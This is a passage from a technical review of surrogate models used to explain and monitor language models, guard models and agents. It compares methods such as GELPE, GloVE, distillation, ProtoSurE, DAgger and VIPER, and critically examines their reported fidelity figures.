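1. A local explanation method, such as LIME, scores how much each word contributed to each of the model's decisions.
2. GELPE averages the scores over many texts and keeps the top 50 to 250 words for each class.
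3. It records which of these words each text contains, and which pairs of them occur in order within a span of five words.
4. CART fits a tree to the model's decisions using these yes-or-no features, and each leaf becomes a rule in an ordered list.

The targets were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than current ones, each trained to classify one kind of text. On held-out texts, the best rule lists matched BERT on 94.0% of YouTube comments (spam or not) and 95.7% of tweets about protests in Baltimore (sorted by the moral values they express), but on only 62.6% of tweets about Hurricane Sandy. The best result for text messages was 91.8%, but about 87% of the messages in that collection are legitimate, so a rule list that never predicted spam would have come within about five points of that figure.

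High fidelity also required many rules. For tweets about the 2016 American election, the most faithful list matched BERT 76.8% of the time, but it had 369 rules with an average of 18 conditions each, too many for anyone to hold in mind. A list with 16 rules and about four conditions each still reached 70.5%. A long list can also run more slowly than the model it approximates. The largest one for tweets about Black Lives Matter took 0.235 seconds per tweet, while BERT took 0.028 seconds without a graphics card.

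The explanation method also affects how closely the rules match the model. Agiollo and colleagues tried seven methods, and most pairs barely agreed on which words were important. On the YouTube comments, with 50 words per class, the rules matched BERT 88.0% of the time with words selected by LIME and 43.2% with words selected by SHAP, another popular method. The target, texts and tree algorithm were the same in both cases.

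### Rules made of concepts

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from concepts, which can express conditions that a list of words can't, such as "the customer is only joking". It explains guard models, which are language models that classify text as harmful or harmless. Its method uses CLoVE to explain single decisions, then GloVE to merge those explanations into rules for the whole policy.

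CLoVE first prompts a second language model to argue for each possible decision and reduce its arguments to concepts. LIME then identifies the words that pushed the guard model towards each decision, and a verifier language model discards any concept that these words don't support. In one example, a guard model wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. CLoVE explained that the question was judged harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and the genuine inquiry. The words "cut off" supported the BECAUSE part, and "fish" and "cooking" supported the DESPITE part.

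Gajcin and colleagues say they verified that the concepts are sufficient to change the outcome, but their verifier only checks that a concept fits the important words. A stricter test would be to remove or add the concept and query the guard model again.

GloVE puts all the concepts into a graph, with links between the BECAUSE and DESPITE concepts of the same explanation. It then groups similar concepts, has a language model propose labels for each group, and uses the program FactReasoner to estimate how likely each concept is to entail each label. "Stabbing", for example, entails "violence". GloVE picks the label that the most concepts entail, replaces those concepts with it, moves their links to it, and repeats the process. The guarantee that a label still covers the original concepts weakens because GloVE multiplies it by the entailment threshold in each round. With a threshold of 0.9,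 the combined factor would be 0.59 after five rounds.

The final rules have the form "harmful IF violence DESPITE fictional context". A rule with a DESPITE part applies only when the text contains the main concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts, so this rule doesn't apply to a violent text with no fictional context. If the guard model sometimes judged texts with both concepts harmless, there may also be a rule "harmless IF fictional context DESPITE violence". Both rules then apply to every text that contains both concepts.

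The experiments used two guard models, Granite Guardian 3.2 and LlamaGuard 3.3, and seven data sets of potentially harmful text, with GELPE as the baseline. The table gives the share of texts on which the rules matched the guard model.

| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
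| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

GloVE did at least as well as GELPE on every data set for Granite Guardian. For LlamaGuard, GELPE matched or beat GloVE on six of the seven, but on three of those GloVE had a much higher F1 score, which depends on how well the rules find one class. The highest figures come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which are the easiest cases because they contain only harmful prompts. A competent guard model flags nearly all of them, so the single rule "everything is harmful" would also be very faithful. On the four data sets at the bottom of the table, which mix harmful and harmless text, GloVE's fidelity was between 57% and 84%.

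Removing the entailment check seems to have large but inconsistent effects. Without it, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests, where the rules gave the opposite answer to Granite Guardian every time, presumably because they classified everything as harmless. But on OpenAIMod, fidelity to LlamaGuard rose from 56% to 73%. The figures for the complete method in this comparison also differ from those in the table, by up to nine points across the data sets, which suggests that rerunning the pipeline can produce noticeably different rules.

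Gajcin and colleagues also tested robustness by rewriting 100 texts from each of five data sets. When they surrounded OpenAIMod texts with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while that of GloVE's rules rose by four. They count this in the rules' favour, but it is a failure for a surrogate, because Granite Guardian changed its decisions and the rules did not reproduce those changes. The two had almost the same accuracy on the original data set. If that was also true of these 100 texts, their accuracies differed by about 33 points after the change, so the rules matched the model on at most about two thirds of the texts.

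### Whether people can use the rules

Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from their own organisation, gave one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's, and asked each person to predict whether the guard model would classify each of ten XSTest prompts as harmful. XSTest is a hard test because many of its prompts sound dangerous but aren't. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, not a significant difference. The GloVE group rated its rules higher on every satisfaction question, but only the difference in usefulness was significant (p = 0.04), and with several questions one such result could be luck.

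The paper concludes that the rules are highly faithful but hard to understand. This may be true, but the study can't establish it, because the rules weren't very faithful on XSTest. They matched Granite Guardian on 74% of prompts and LlamaGuard on 60%, so a person who applied them perfectly could expect to be right about that often. If the study's guard model was LlamaGuard, the participants did as well as the rules allowed. The study also had no group without rules, so it's unclear whether either set of rules helped.

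A better study would record what the rules predict for each prompt and compare it with both the person's answer and the model's. The rules are hard to apply if people often depart from them, and unfaithful to the model if people follow them and are still wrong. The study could also test people on prompts where the rules are known to match the model, since any errors must then come from the person.

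The first problem is likely even when the rules are faithful. Applying GELPE's rules takes no judgment, but a person may have to check dozens of conditions in order. GloVE's rules are closer to how people talk, but two readers can disagree about whether a question about fish contains "distressing imagery", and they may misapply DESPITE because its meaning in the rules is unusual. In the refund example, a manager with a sixteen-rule tree could still misjudge a request by applying "contains a legal threat" differently from the program that labelled the training data. The 97% fidelity applies when the tree uses the program's labels, so a person using the tree may do worse.

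### Fidelity, size and stability

The broadest recent comparison of tree and rule surrogates, by Mairhöfer and colleagues, tested 12 methods on 11 simulated problems and 67 real data sets. The surrogates were fitted to random forests, ensembles of 500 decision trees that classify or predict from tables of data, so the rankings may not carry over to language models.

On the 39 real classification tasks, inTrees, which builds an ordered rule list from the forest's own paths, matched the forest's predictions most closely on average. Conditional inference trees and CART trees fitted to the forest's predictions came next, and the CART trees did best on the largest data sets. Because inTrees needs access to the inside of the forest, only the other two could be applied to a language model. When the target was a number, SLIM, a tree with a small additive model in each leaf, came closest on 23 of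 28 data sets. This suggests trying such trees when the target model's output is a probability or a score.

Most of the methods produced small models, partly because the study limited their size. In the simulated classification problems, the CART and conditional inference trees, RuleFit and inTrees used five to nine splits or conditions. The most compact method, which builds one tree to resemble the forest's structure, used two to five but often matched the forest's predictions less closely. A model could also match the forest's predictions closely while using rather different variables. RuleFit did this in a simulation of the "exactly one of two" pattern, where its predictions were the closest to the forest's.

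Mairhöfer and colleagues did not measure stability, meaning how similar the surrogates are when refitted to slightly different data. They note that Herbinger and colleagues measured it in 2024 for four kinds of tree, using the Rand index. This is the share of input pairs on which two trees agree, meaning that both trees put the two inputs in the same leaf or both put them in different leaves.

Single trees are unstable because CART picks the question that reduces impurity most, even if another is nearly as good. In the refund example, asking about legal threats reduces impurity by 0.0128. If "mentions a lawyer" reduces it by 0.0127, changing a few requests in the sample could change which question ranks first. A new first question changes which requests reach every node below it, so the rest of the tree may look completely different. The two trees may still give the same decision on nearly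 every request.

Optimal search doesn't remove this problem, because many trees are often almost equally good. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that list all the near-optimal trees for a data set (its Rashomon set), and note that equally accurate models can disagree about many individual cases. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observed in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many different local surrogates can also explain the same input about equally well. They take advantage of this by choosing a few local models, often as few as five, that together cover most inputs.

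Some methods try to make the rules themselves more stable. SIRUS, one of the 12 in the comparison, grows a forest of trees on the target's answers, allows only a limited set of thresholds, and keeps the rules that recur in many trees. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that it can leave out less common patterns. In the refund example, those could include the rules for escalation.

Analysts monitoring a model can fit the tree several times to different samples of the same model's answers and measure how often the resulting trees disagree on a common set of inputs. The old version's tree and the new version's are evidence of drift only if they disagree more often than these repeated fits do. Analysts can also avoid comparing two trees by fitting a single tree to the inputs on which the versions disagree.

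## Using a small neural model as the surrogate

A small neural model takes the text itself as input, so it doesn't lose the information that a tree or rule list loses when text is turned into features. It can learn that "take this further" and "you'll hear from my solicitor" mean much the same thing. But nobody can read its rules, so it is a reasonable choice if the surrogate only has to predict decisions and a poor one if an auditor wants a description of the policy.

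Small models are also cheap to run. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for GPT-4o and $0.07 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. At those prices, having the small model read about 36 requests costs as much as having GPT-4o read one.

### Predicting refusals

Reuter and Schulze (2023) ran an early test of the idea in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trying to predict from a question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse to answer it. They labelled 1,706 of ChatGPT's responses by hand and trained a classifier on them that recognised refusals with 96.5% accuracy. They then used this classifier to label ChatGPT's responses to 10,000 Quora questions, and trained three surrogates to predict these labels from the questions. On 985 hand-labelled questions, BERT was right 75.9% of the time,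 a logistic regression on words and short phrases 73.9%, and a random forest 72.2%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a surrogate that always predicted compliance would have been right about 69% of the time. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, and the test sample had about 400 sincere and 600 insincere questions. BERT beat the logistic regression by only two points, or about 20 questions, which is a very small gain for giving up readable weights.

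Refusals were hard for the surrogates to learn partly because the label covered several behaviours. Reuter and Schulze found that responses ranged continuously from compliance to refusal, and sorted them into eight types. Their "refusals" included responses that answered a more acceptable question or disputed the premise. Of the 646 responses they counted as refusals, 300 were not outright rejections. They also expected ChatGPT's randomness to limit any predictor's accuracy, but doubted that theirs had reached this limit. They did not repeat calls to measure it.

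The logistic regression was at least interpretable. Words such as "trump", "muslims" and "stupid" raised the predicted probability of refusal, and "what are" lowered it. But Reuter and Schulze could not tell whether ChatGPT reacted to controversial names or whether people who mention those names tend to ask questions it would refuse anyway.

### Asking the model to predict itself

A surrogate may be unnecessary if the target model can predict its own decisions. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models, all since superseded, to predict whether they would refuse a request and rate their confidence from one to five. Gondil then sent the same request in a new conversation and compared the response with the prediction. The 300 requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and each came in three wordings.

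| Model | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy on requests it usually accepted | Accuracy on requests it usually refused | Accuracy at top confidence (share of predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 98.3% (85.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 96.4% (65.2%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 89.8% (87.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 76.3% (79.1%) |

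The two middle columns cover borderline requests, which a model refused in some wordings and accepted in others. With three wordings, a borderline request has either one refusal or two, so anyone who knew the more common response to each request could be right 67% of the time by always predicting that response. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and the Claude models did roughly ten percentage points better. The high overall figures come mostly from requests that each model treated the same way every time. Gondil also concludes that real ambiguity is rare, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But a request with three wordings can only have a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so this design could hardly have produced rates in that range.

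Keeping only the most confident predictions helped the Claude models but not the others. Llama was less accurate at top confidence than overall, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came at top confidence.

Self-prediction also depends on how the model interprets "refuse". Gondil's main analysis counts a partial refusal, such as declining one part of a request and helping with another, as a refusal. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changes. A surrogate avoids this problem because it is trained on labels that follow the analyst's definition.

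Gondil's accuracies are much higher than Reuter and Schulze's, but the requests and models were too different for a fair comparison, which would require training a surrogate on the same requests. Self-prediction needs a call to the target for each request, so it saves little money. It also can't show how an older version of the model behaved, as a frozen surrogate can, because its predictions come from the current version.

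### Training a student on the target's answers

*Distillation* means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If the output is a decision, the student learns to give a high probability to whichever decision the teacher made. If it is a whole reply, the student learns to give a high probability to each successive token of the teacher's text. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

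loss = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's reply, and the sum runs over all the training pairs. The analyst needs only the replies, so this works on a closed model.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) tested how closely such students resemble their teachers. The teachers were Qwen and Llama models with about three billion parameters, and the students were models from the same families with half a billion and one billion. Hasan generated 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, such as coding, summarisation and requests near a safety boundary, and used 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Hasan trained the students with LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

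To compare replies, Hasan converted each one into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the cosine of the angle between the student's vector and the teacher's. A value of one means the vectors point in the same direction. Training raised the average from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen student and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama student. The students' replies were already close to their teachers' before training, presumably because related models write similar answers to most questions.

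Similar text doesn't guarantee the same decision. In the invented refund example, "We have passed your request to a colleague" and "We have processed your request" are similar, but only the first is an escalation. Hasan's results suggest that this matters in practice. With 4,000 training prompts instead of 500, Qwen's similarity rose from 0.834 to 0.863, but the share of prompts on which student and teacher agreed about refusing rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%. If the teacher refused one prompt in eight, a student that never refused would agree with it about as often. Someone who wants a surrogate of a decision should therefore train and test it on that decision, even if the target writes a full reply.

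### Distinguishing advantage

Hasan's main measure comes from cryptography. In the basic game, a judge sends prompts to a hidden model, which is the teacher or the student with equal probability, and guesses which one replied. The judge's *distinguishing advantage* is

advantage = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|

A judge's advantage is zero if the judge does no better than a coin toss and 0.5 if the judge is always right. Hasan calls a student indistinguishable up to ε if no judge in a stated class, limited to q queries and a computing budget t, has an advantage above ε on a stated mix of prompts. In practice, analysts can only try a few judges and report the highest advantage they find, so a low advantage may mean that the student is good or that the judges were weak.

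The results depended heavily on the choice of classifier. Hasan trained two small ones, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to label single replies as the teacher's or the student's. DistilBERT was right about Qwen's replies 77.8% of the time before distillation and 59.8% after. For the distilled Llama student, DistilBERT was right 54.5% of the time and RoBERTa 49.9%, which is no better than chance. An analyst who had tried only RoBERTa would have found no difference between the Llama student and its teacher.

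In a separate test, Hasan gave a Llama model a prompt with both Qwen replies and asked which was the teacher's. Because language models often favour one position, Hasan asked twice, swapping the order of the replies, and kept only the cases in which the Llama model picked the same reply both times. The advantage was 0.158 before distillation and 0.081 after.

These figures leave out the cases where the judge changed its pick. It was consistent on 64.4% of prompts before distillation and 53.4% after, while a judge guessing at random would be consistent on half. If the inconsistent cases are counted as random guesses, the advantage over all prompts falls from about 0.10 to 0.04. The judge could still tell the two apart only slightly better than chance.

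The remaining differences were largest for prompts about style and format, prompts with typos or other noise, technical questions and coding. Results for prompts near a safety boundary were close to chance. However, the categories are small (the test set has only 60 noisy prompts), and a trained classifier's results differed. For Qwen, it did best on safety prompts, at 58.3%, and slightly worse than chance on style. In 13 of 20 comparisons its accuracy was exactly 50.0%, the score a classifier would get by giving every reply the same label. The results are good evidence that differences remain, but weaker evidence of which kinds of prompt show them.

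This test is stricter than necessary for many surrogates. The refund company doesn't care whether the student uses bullet points as often as the target does, as long as it escalates the same requests. Hasan also defines a version of the game in which the judge sees only the prompt and a label for the decision, which is a better test for a surrogate that models decisions.

### Choosing the training prompts

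Since each training example requires a call to the target, it seems sensible to query the target on prompts the student gets wrong. Hasan tried this with Qwen. One method trained a student on 500 prompts, then added new prompts on which its replies differed most from the target's. Another did the same within each category, so that no category was neglected. The baseline, stratified random sampling, picked prompts at random while keeping each category's share fixed.

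| Training prompts | Stratified random | Largest disagreement | Largest disagreement within each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8451 | 0.8449 | 0.8455 |
| 2,000 | 0.8533 | 0.8515 | 0.8511 |
| 4,000 | 0.8625 | 0.8597 | 0.8615 |

Neither method consistently beat random sampling on similarity. In the last row, all three methods had used all 4,000 training prompts, yet their results still differed by up to 0.0028. The differences in the other rows are smaller than that, so they may be noise.

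Hasan suggests that choosing prompts by disagreement concentrates on unusual ones and reduces coverage. Noise in the target's answers could cause a similar problem. If the target escalates the same request only half the time, a student will often disagree with it however much it learns, and the method will keep choosing such requests. An analyst can reduce the problem by repeating a few calls before treating a disagreement as an error. The result is for average similarity across ten categories of similar size, so it doesn't show that random sampling is good enough for rare decisions.

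### Using an existing model as a proxy

A small model may be able to serve as a surrogate without being trained on the expensive model's answers. Liu and colleagues use existing small models this way to explain single decisions with LIME or a version of SHAP, which they ran with 1,000 altered copies of each input. Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's decisions by querying GPT-4o itself would take 50,000 calls and cost more than $100, so the small model answers the altered copies instead.

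A proxy's explanation is useful only if it also holds for the target, so Liu and colleagues screen the proxy in two stages:

1. Before using a proxy for a task, they take inputs on which both models give the same answer and explain each one twice, once using the proxy and once using the target. They then test statistically whether the proxy's explanations are at least 90% as faithful to the target as the target's own. Sampling stops when a 95% confidence interval settles the question, or after 50 inputs.
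2. For each new input, they check whether the two models give the same answer. If they do, the proxy supplies the explanation. If not, the method pays for an explanation from the target.

The second stage needs the target's answer, so this method explains decisions the target has already made and can't predict new ones.

The paper's "over 90% fidelity" is a ratio of two fidelities. The fidelity of a LIME explanation is the share of altered copies of the input on which its linear model predicts the target's answer. For film reviews, explanations made with the proxy, Qwen 2.5 7B, predicted GPT-4o's answers on 70.9% of altered copies, and explanations made with GPT-4o itself did so on 78.4%. The ratio is 90.4%, although the proxy's explanations were wrong on nearly three in ten altered reviews. On another sentiment task, the two fidelities were 89.6% and 91.7%.

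Fidelity of this kind can be high even if the two models depend on different words. If only 10% of the altered copies change the target's answer, an explanation that always predicts "no change" is right 90% of the time without identifying any important words.

More convincing evidence comes from using the explanations to change the target's prompts and measuring its performance. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then used the explanations to choose which examples to remove. On one sentiment task, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the proxy's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after random deletion. In a second test, they removed the least important examples from a prompt for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. With the proxy's explanations, they could shorten prompts about 91% as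 much as with GPT-4o's own.

When the screening approved a proxy for a task, the proxy met the 90% standard in 98.9% of cases on average, though with LIME the screening also rejected about a fifth of the proxies that would have met it. Liu and colleagues report an average cost saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o. The saving was smaller on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where even the best proxy saved only about 80%. They warn that small models may be poor proxies for tasks that need difficult reasoning.

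### Matching answers and matching reasons

As Chlenski and colleagues' comparison of eleven models showed, models that agree on answers can depend on different parts of the text. The task was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. *Prediction fidelity* is r², the share of variation that two models' log-odds have in common across questions. *Attribution fidelity* is the r² between the two models' attributions, which come from deleting one sentence at a time:

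attribution of a sentence = log-odds with the full prompt − log-odds without that sentence

The median pair of models had a prediction fidelity of 0.718 and an attribution fidelity of 0.451. Random variation between runs can't explain the lower figure, because repeated runs of the same model had an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168.

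Two models agree on answers partly because both can tell true statements from false ones. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found a prediction fidelity of 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was no. The two models usually agreed on whether the answer was yes or no, but agreed much less on how clear the case was. A test set with many obvious cases of each decision can inflate a surrogate's fidelity in the same way.

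The same analysis limits what one can conclude from the gap between 0.718 and 0.451. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappears. Median prediction fidelity was 0.498 for yes and 0.407 for no, and attribution fidelity was about 0.43 for both. When both models were right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity (0.559 against 0.214 for yes, and 0.508 against 0.197 for no). One reason is that these questions all lie on the same side of the decision, which leaves less variation in the log-odds for the models to share. So models don't always agree more on answers than on reasons, but one still can't tell how well they agree on reasons just from how well they agree on answers.

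In a case study of GPT-4o, a surrogate's explanation was more likely to be right when one sentence strongly supported the answer. On the third of questions where this was so, Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open surrogate, identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. A random pick would be right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the cases in which its explanation was right. Checking that two models give the same answer, as Liu and colleagues do for each input, is therefore a useful filter, but it can't guarantee that the surrogate's explanation also applies to the other model.

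A difference between the target's reasons and the student's matters most when the inputs change. Suppose the target decides according to one feature of the text and the student according to another, and the two features lead to different decisions on 1% of logged inputs. The student's fidelity on the log is 99%. If the inputs change so that the features conflict on 10% of them, fidelity falls to 90%, although neither model has changed. In the invented refund example, the target might react to legal threats while the student reacts to large amounts, which often appear in the same letters. If a consumer website publishes a template letter that threatens legal action over small sums, the target will escalate the resulting letters and the student would not. A monitor that compared the two could easily wrongly report this as a change in the target.

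Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question, on a task about whether one statement follows from another. More structured prompts raised the average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. But the changes that the new prompts caused in one model were mostly unrelated to those in another, with an average r² of 0.092. The r² was only 0.095 even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose prediction fidelity was 0.84. Some of these changes may be small and noisy, but we can't rely on a proxy that agrees with the target under one prompt to show how the target will react to another.

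A student trained on the target's answers might share more of its reasons than an unrelated proxy does. Hasan's study doesn't settle this, but an analyst could test it by removing or altering one part of each held-out input, sending the result to both models, and counting how often both decisions change. This test doesn't need probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families for that reason. Adding some of the altered inputs to the training set would also give the student direct evidence of what the target responds to.

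### Keeping readable prototypes

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, a compromise between a readable surrogate and a neural one. It processes the text with a neural network but makes the final decision with a simple sum. To build the surrogate, the method converts every sentence in the training texts into a vector and groups similar vectors into clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a *prototype*, described by the training sentence closest to it. Training then adjusts the prototypes and gives each one a weight for each possible decision, so that the surrogate's outputs match the target's.

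To classify a new text, ProtoSurE compares each sentence with every prototype, multiplies the similarities by the weights, and adds up the results. In Wei and colleagues' example, a hotel review contains three sentences:

- "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95 for "positive", so it adds 0.87.
- A sentence about helpful staff adds 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.70 through a service prototype.
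- A sentence about breakfast adds 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 through a breakfast prototype.

The total is 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative", so the surrogate predicts that the target will call the review positive. For simplicity, this example leaves out each sentence's similarity to the other prototypes, which also counts toward the totals.

Across four small open models and four data sets, ProtoSurE matched the target's decision 89.6% of the time on average. It matched Qwen 2.5 7B on 98.6% of hotel reviews and 87.0% of consumer complaints, but matched Llama 3.2 3B on only 70.2% of Wikipedia entries sorted into four topics. It also identified influential sentences better than SHAP and three other methods on most measures, such as how much the target's output changes when those sentences are removed.

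The best version uses scores from inside the target that show which words influenced its decision. These scores aren't available for a closed model, but leaving them out lowered average agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 points. On GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, ProtoSurE did better than the alternatives on all six measures of explanation quality, though sometimes by as little as 0.001.

It is less clear whether the prototypes are readable. Wei and colleagues give examples but don't test whether people can predict the target's decisions from the prototypes. They tried up to 4,000 prototypes, and their explanation measures generally improved as the number rose, but thousands are too many for a person to review as a description of a policy. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), agreement mostly levelled off at 20 to 40 prototypes, which a person could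 read through. Even then, the neural network that computes the similarities remains opaque, so a reader can see that a sentence resembles the cleanliness prototype but not why the similarity is 0.92.

Adding up sentence scores also limits which policies ProtoSurE can imitate. According to the earlier version, the method ignores the order of sentences and may miss interactions between them. A customer might write, "My brother says I should sue. I told him not to be silly." The second sentence changes the meaning of the first, but ProtoSurE scores each separately. It can learn that sentences like the second count against escalation in general, but not that they matter only after a legal threat.

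ProtoSurE needs little training data for some tasks. Trained on 128 hotel reviews, it matched Llama 3.1 8B 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.4% when trained on 1,024. Such a small sample may not be enough for rare decisions. In the invented refund example, the model escalates 4% of requests, so a random sample of 128 would contain about five escalations. The clustering might then not create a separate prototype for legal threats, and the surrogate could miss them while still agreeing with the model on most requests.

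## Surrogates for agents that act over many steps

The surrogates discussed so far imitate single decisions. An *agent* makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what the agent sees next. Suppose the model in the invented refund example becomes an agent that handles each request in 20 steps, such as looking up the order, asking the customer for a receipt and reading the reply. If the surrogate asks for a photograph where the model would have asked for a receipt, the customer writes a different reply, and the surrogate's later decisions are based on a conversation the model would not have had.

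An agent's *state* is the information it has when it acts. The refund agent's state is the conversation so far and the results of its look-ups.

### How errors compound

Suppose an analyst records the model's runs, gives the surrogate each state in them, and finds that it chooses the same action at 97% of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that a 20-step run matches throughout is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

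For 90% of runs to match, the surrogate would need a fidelity of about 99.5% per step.

The errors may not be independent. The share of runs that match throughout could be as high as 97% if the errors all fall in the same few difficult conversations, or as low as 40% if no run contains more than one error. The analyst can find the true figure by counting matching runs instead of matching steps. Noise in the target also matters more in long runs. In the earlier noisy-model example, two calls on the same input agreed 95.2% of the time. At that rate, two 20-step runs of the target itself would match throughout only about 37% of the time.

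These calculations use states from the target's own runs. When the surrogate acts by itself, its first error may lead to a state that the target never reaches. The training data then contain nothing similar, so the 97% no longer applies. The surrogate would choose the wrong action at an average of 0.6 steps per run if its errors were independent, but at about 5.2 if it were wrong at every step after its first error.

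Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on this damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the surrogate's disagreement rate in states that the target visits. Then

expected extra cost ≤ T²ε

In a run of T steps, a surrogate has T chances to make a first error, each with a probability of about ε, and each error can spoil up to T steps. This bounds the expected number of spoiled steps at about εT². With 20 steps and a disagreement rate of 3%, the bound is 12, and doubling the length of the run quadruples it. This is a worst case, but in some problems the number of spoiled steps does grow with the square of the run's length.

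A better bound is possible if ε is the disagreement rate in the states that the surrogate itself reaches:

expected extra cost ≤ uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the target takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of disagreements, u is 1 and the bound is 0.6. If the target can recover from a mistake in a few steps, as when the surrogate asks for the same receipt twice, u is small. But when a mistake can't be undone, such as paying a refund into the wrong account, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of the length.

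The two bounds use different disagreement rates. A surrogate that is wrong 3% of the time in the states the target reaches could be wrong far more often in the states it reaches itself, and we can only measure that second rate by running the surrogate.

### DAgger

DAgger (dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, trains the surrogate on the states it reaches itself:

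1. Record runs in which the target acts, and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Let the surrogate act, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the target what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, fit a new surrogate, and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, the analyst keeps the surrogate that does best in validation runs. The target can also make some of the choices in early rounds, because a poor surrogate may reach states that later surrogates never will.

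Ross and colleagues proved that after roughly T rounds, at least one of the surrogates has an error rate on the states it reaches itself that is only slightly above the error rate of the best surrogate of the chosen type on all the collected data. This guarantee helps little if even that best surrogate fits the data badly, as a very small tree might.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested the method by fitting about 40,000 trees, linear models and small neural networks to policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced better policies than fitting once to the target's runs. The fitted policies almost always matched their targets' rewards on the simple tasks, but on average they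 earned less reward than their targets on the robots and on Atari games. These comparisons of reward don't show how often the fitted policies chose the same actions as their targets.

Using DAgger on a language model agent raises two practical problems. First, the surrogate has to act in order to reach new states. The refund company wouldn't want a half-trained surrogate to answer real customers, so the company would have to simulate them. Second, the target has to label every new state, so a round of 100 runs with 20 steps each takes 2,000 calls to the target.

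### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example where this can be a mistake. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The target walks left, turns off just before the end, and collects 30 points. One surrogate also walks left but misses the turn, so it gets nothing even though it disagrees with the target at only one step. Another walks right and disagrees at almost every step, but finds a different reward of more than 29 points.

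Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to states in which a wrong action is costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the target's policy from then on. V(s) is the total if it follows the target's policy from the start. The weight is the reward the agent loses by taking the worst available action in s instead of following the target's policy. VIPER collects data as DAgger does, samples states in proportion to their weights, and fits an ordinary CART tree to the sample. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER, because it requires a kind of loss function that trees don't have.

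On the Atari game Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, while the smallest DAgger tree with a perfect score had 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because it concentrates on the critical states. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

VIPER's weights are suitable for building a small tree that performs well. They are less suitable for describing the target, because the tree's actions can differ from the target's wherever the choice of action has little effect on the outcome.

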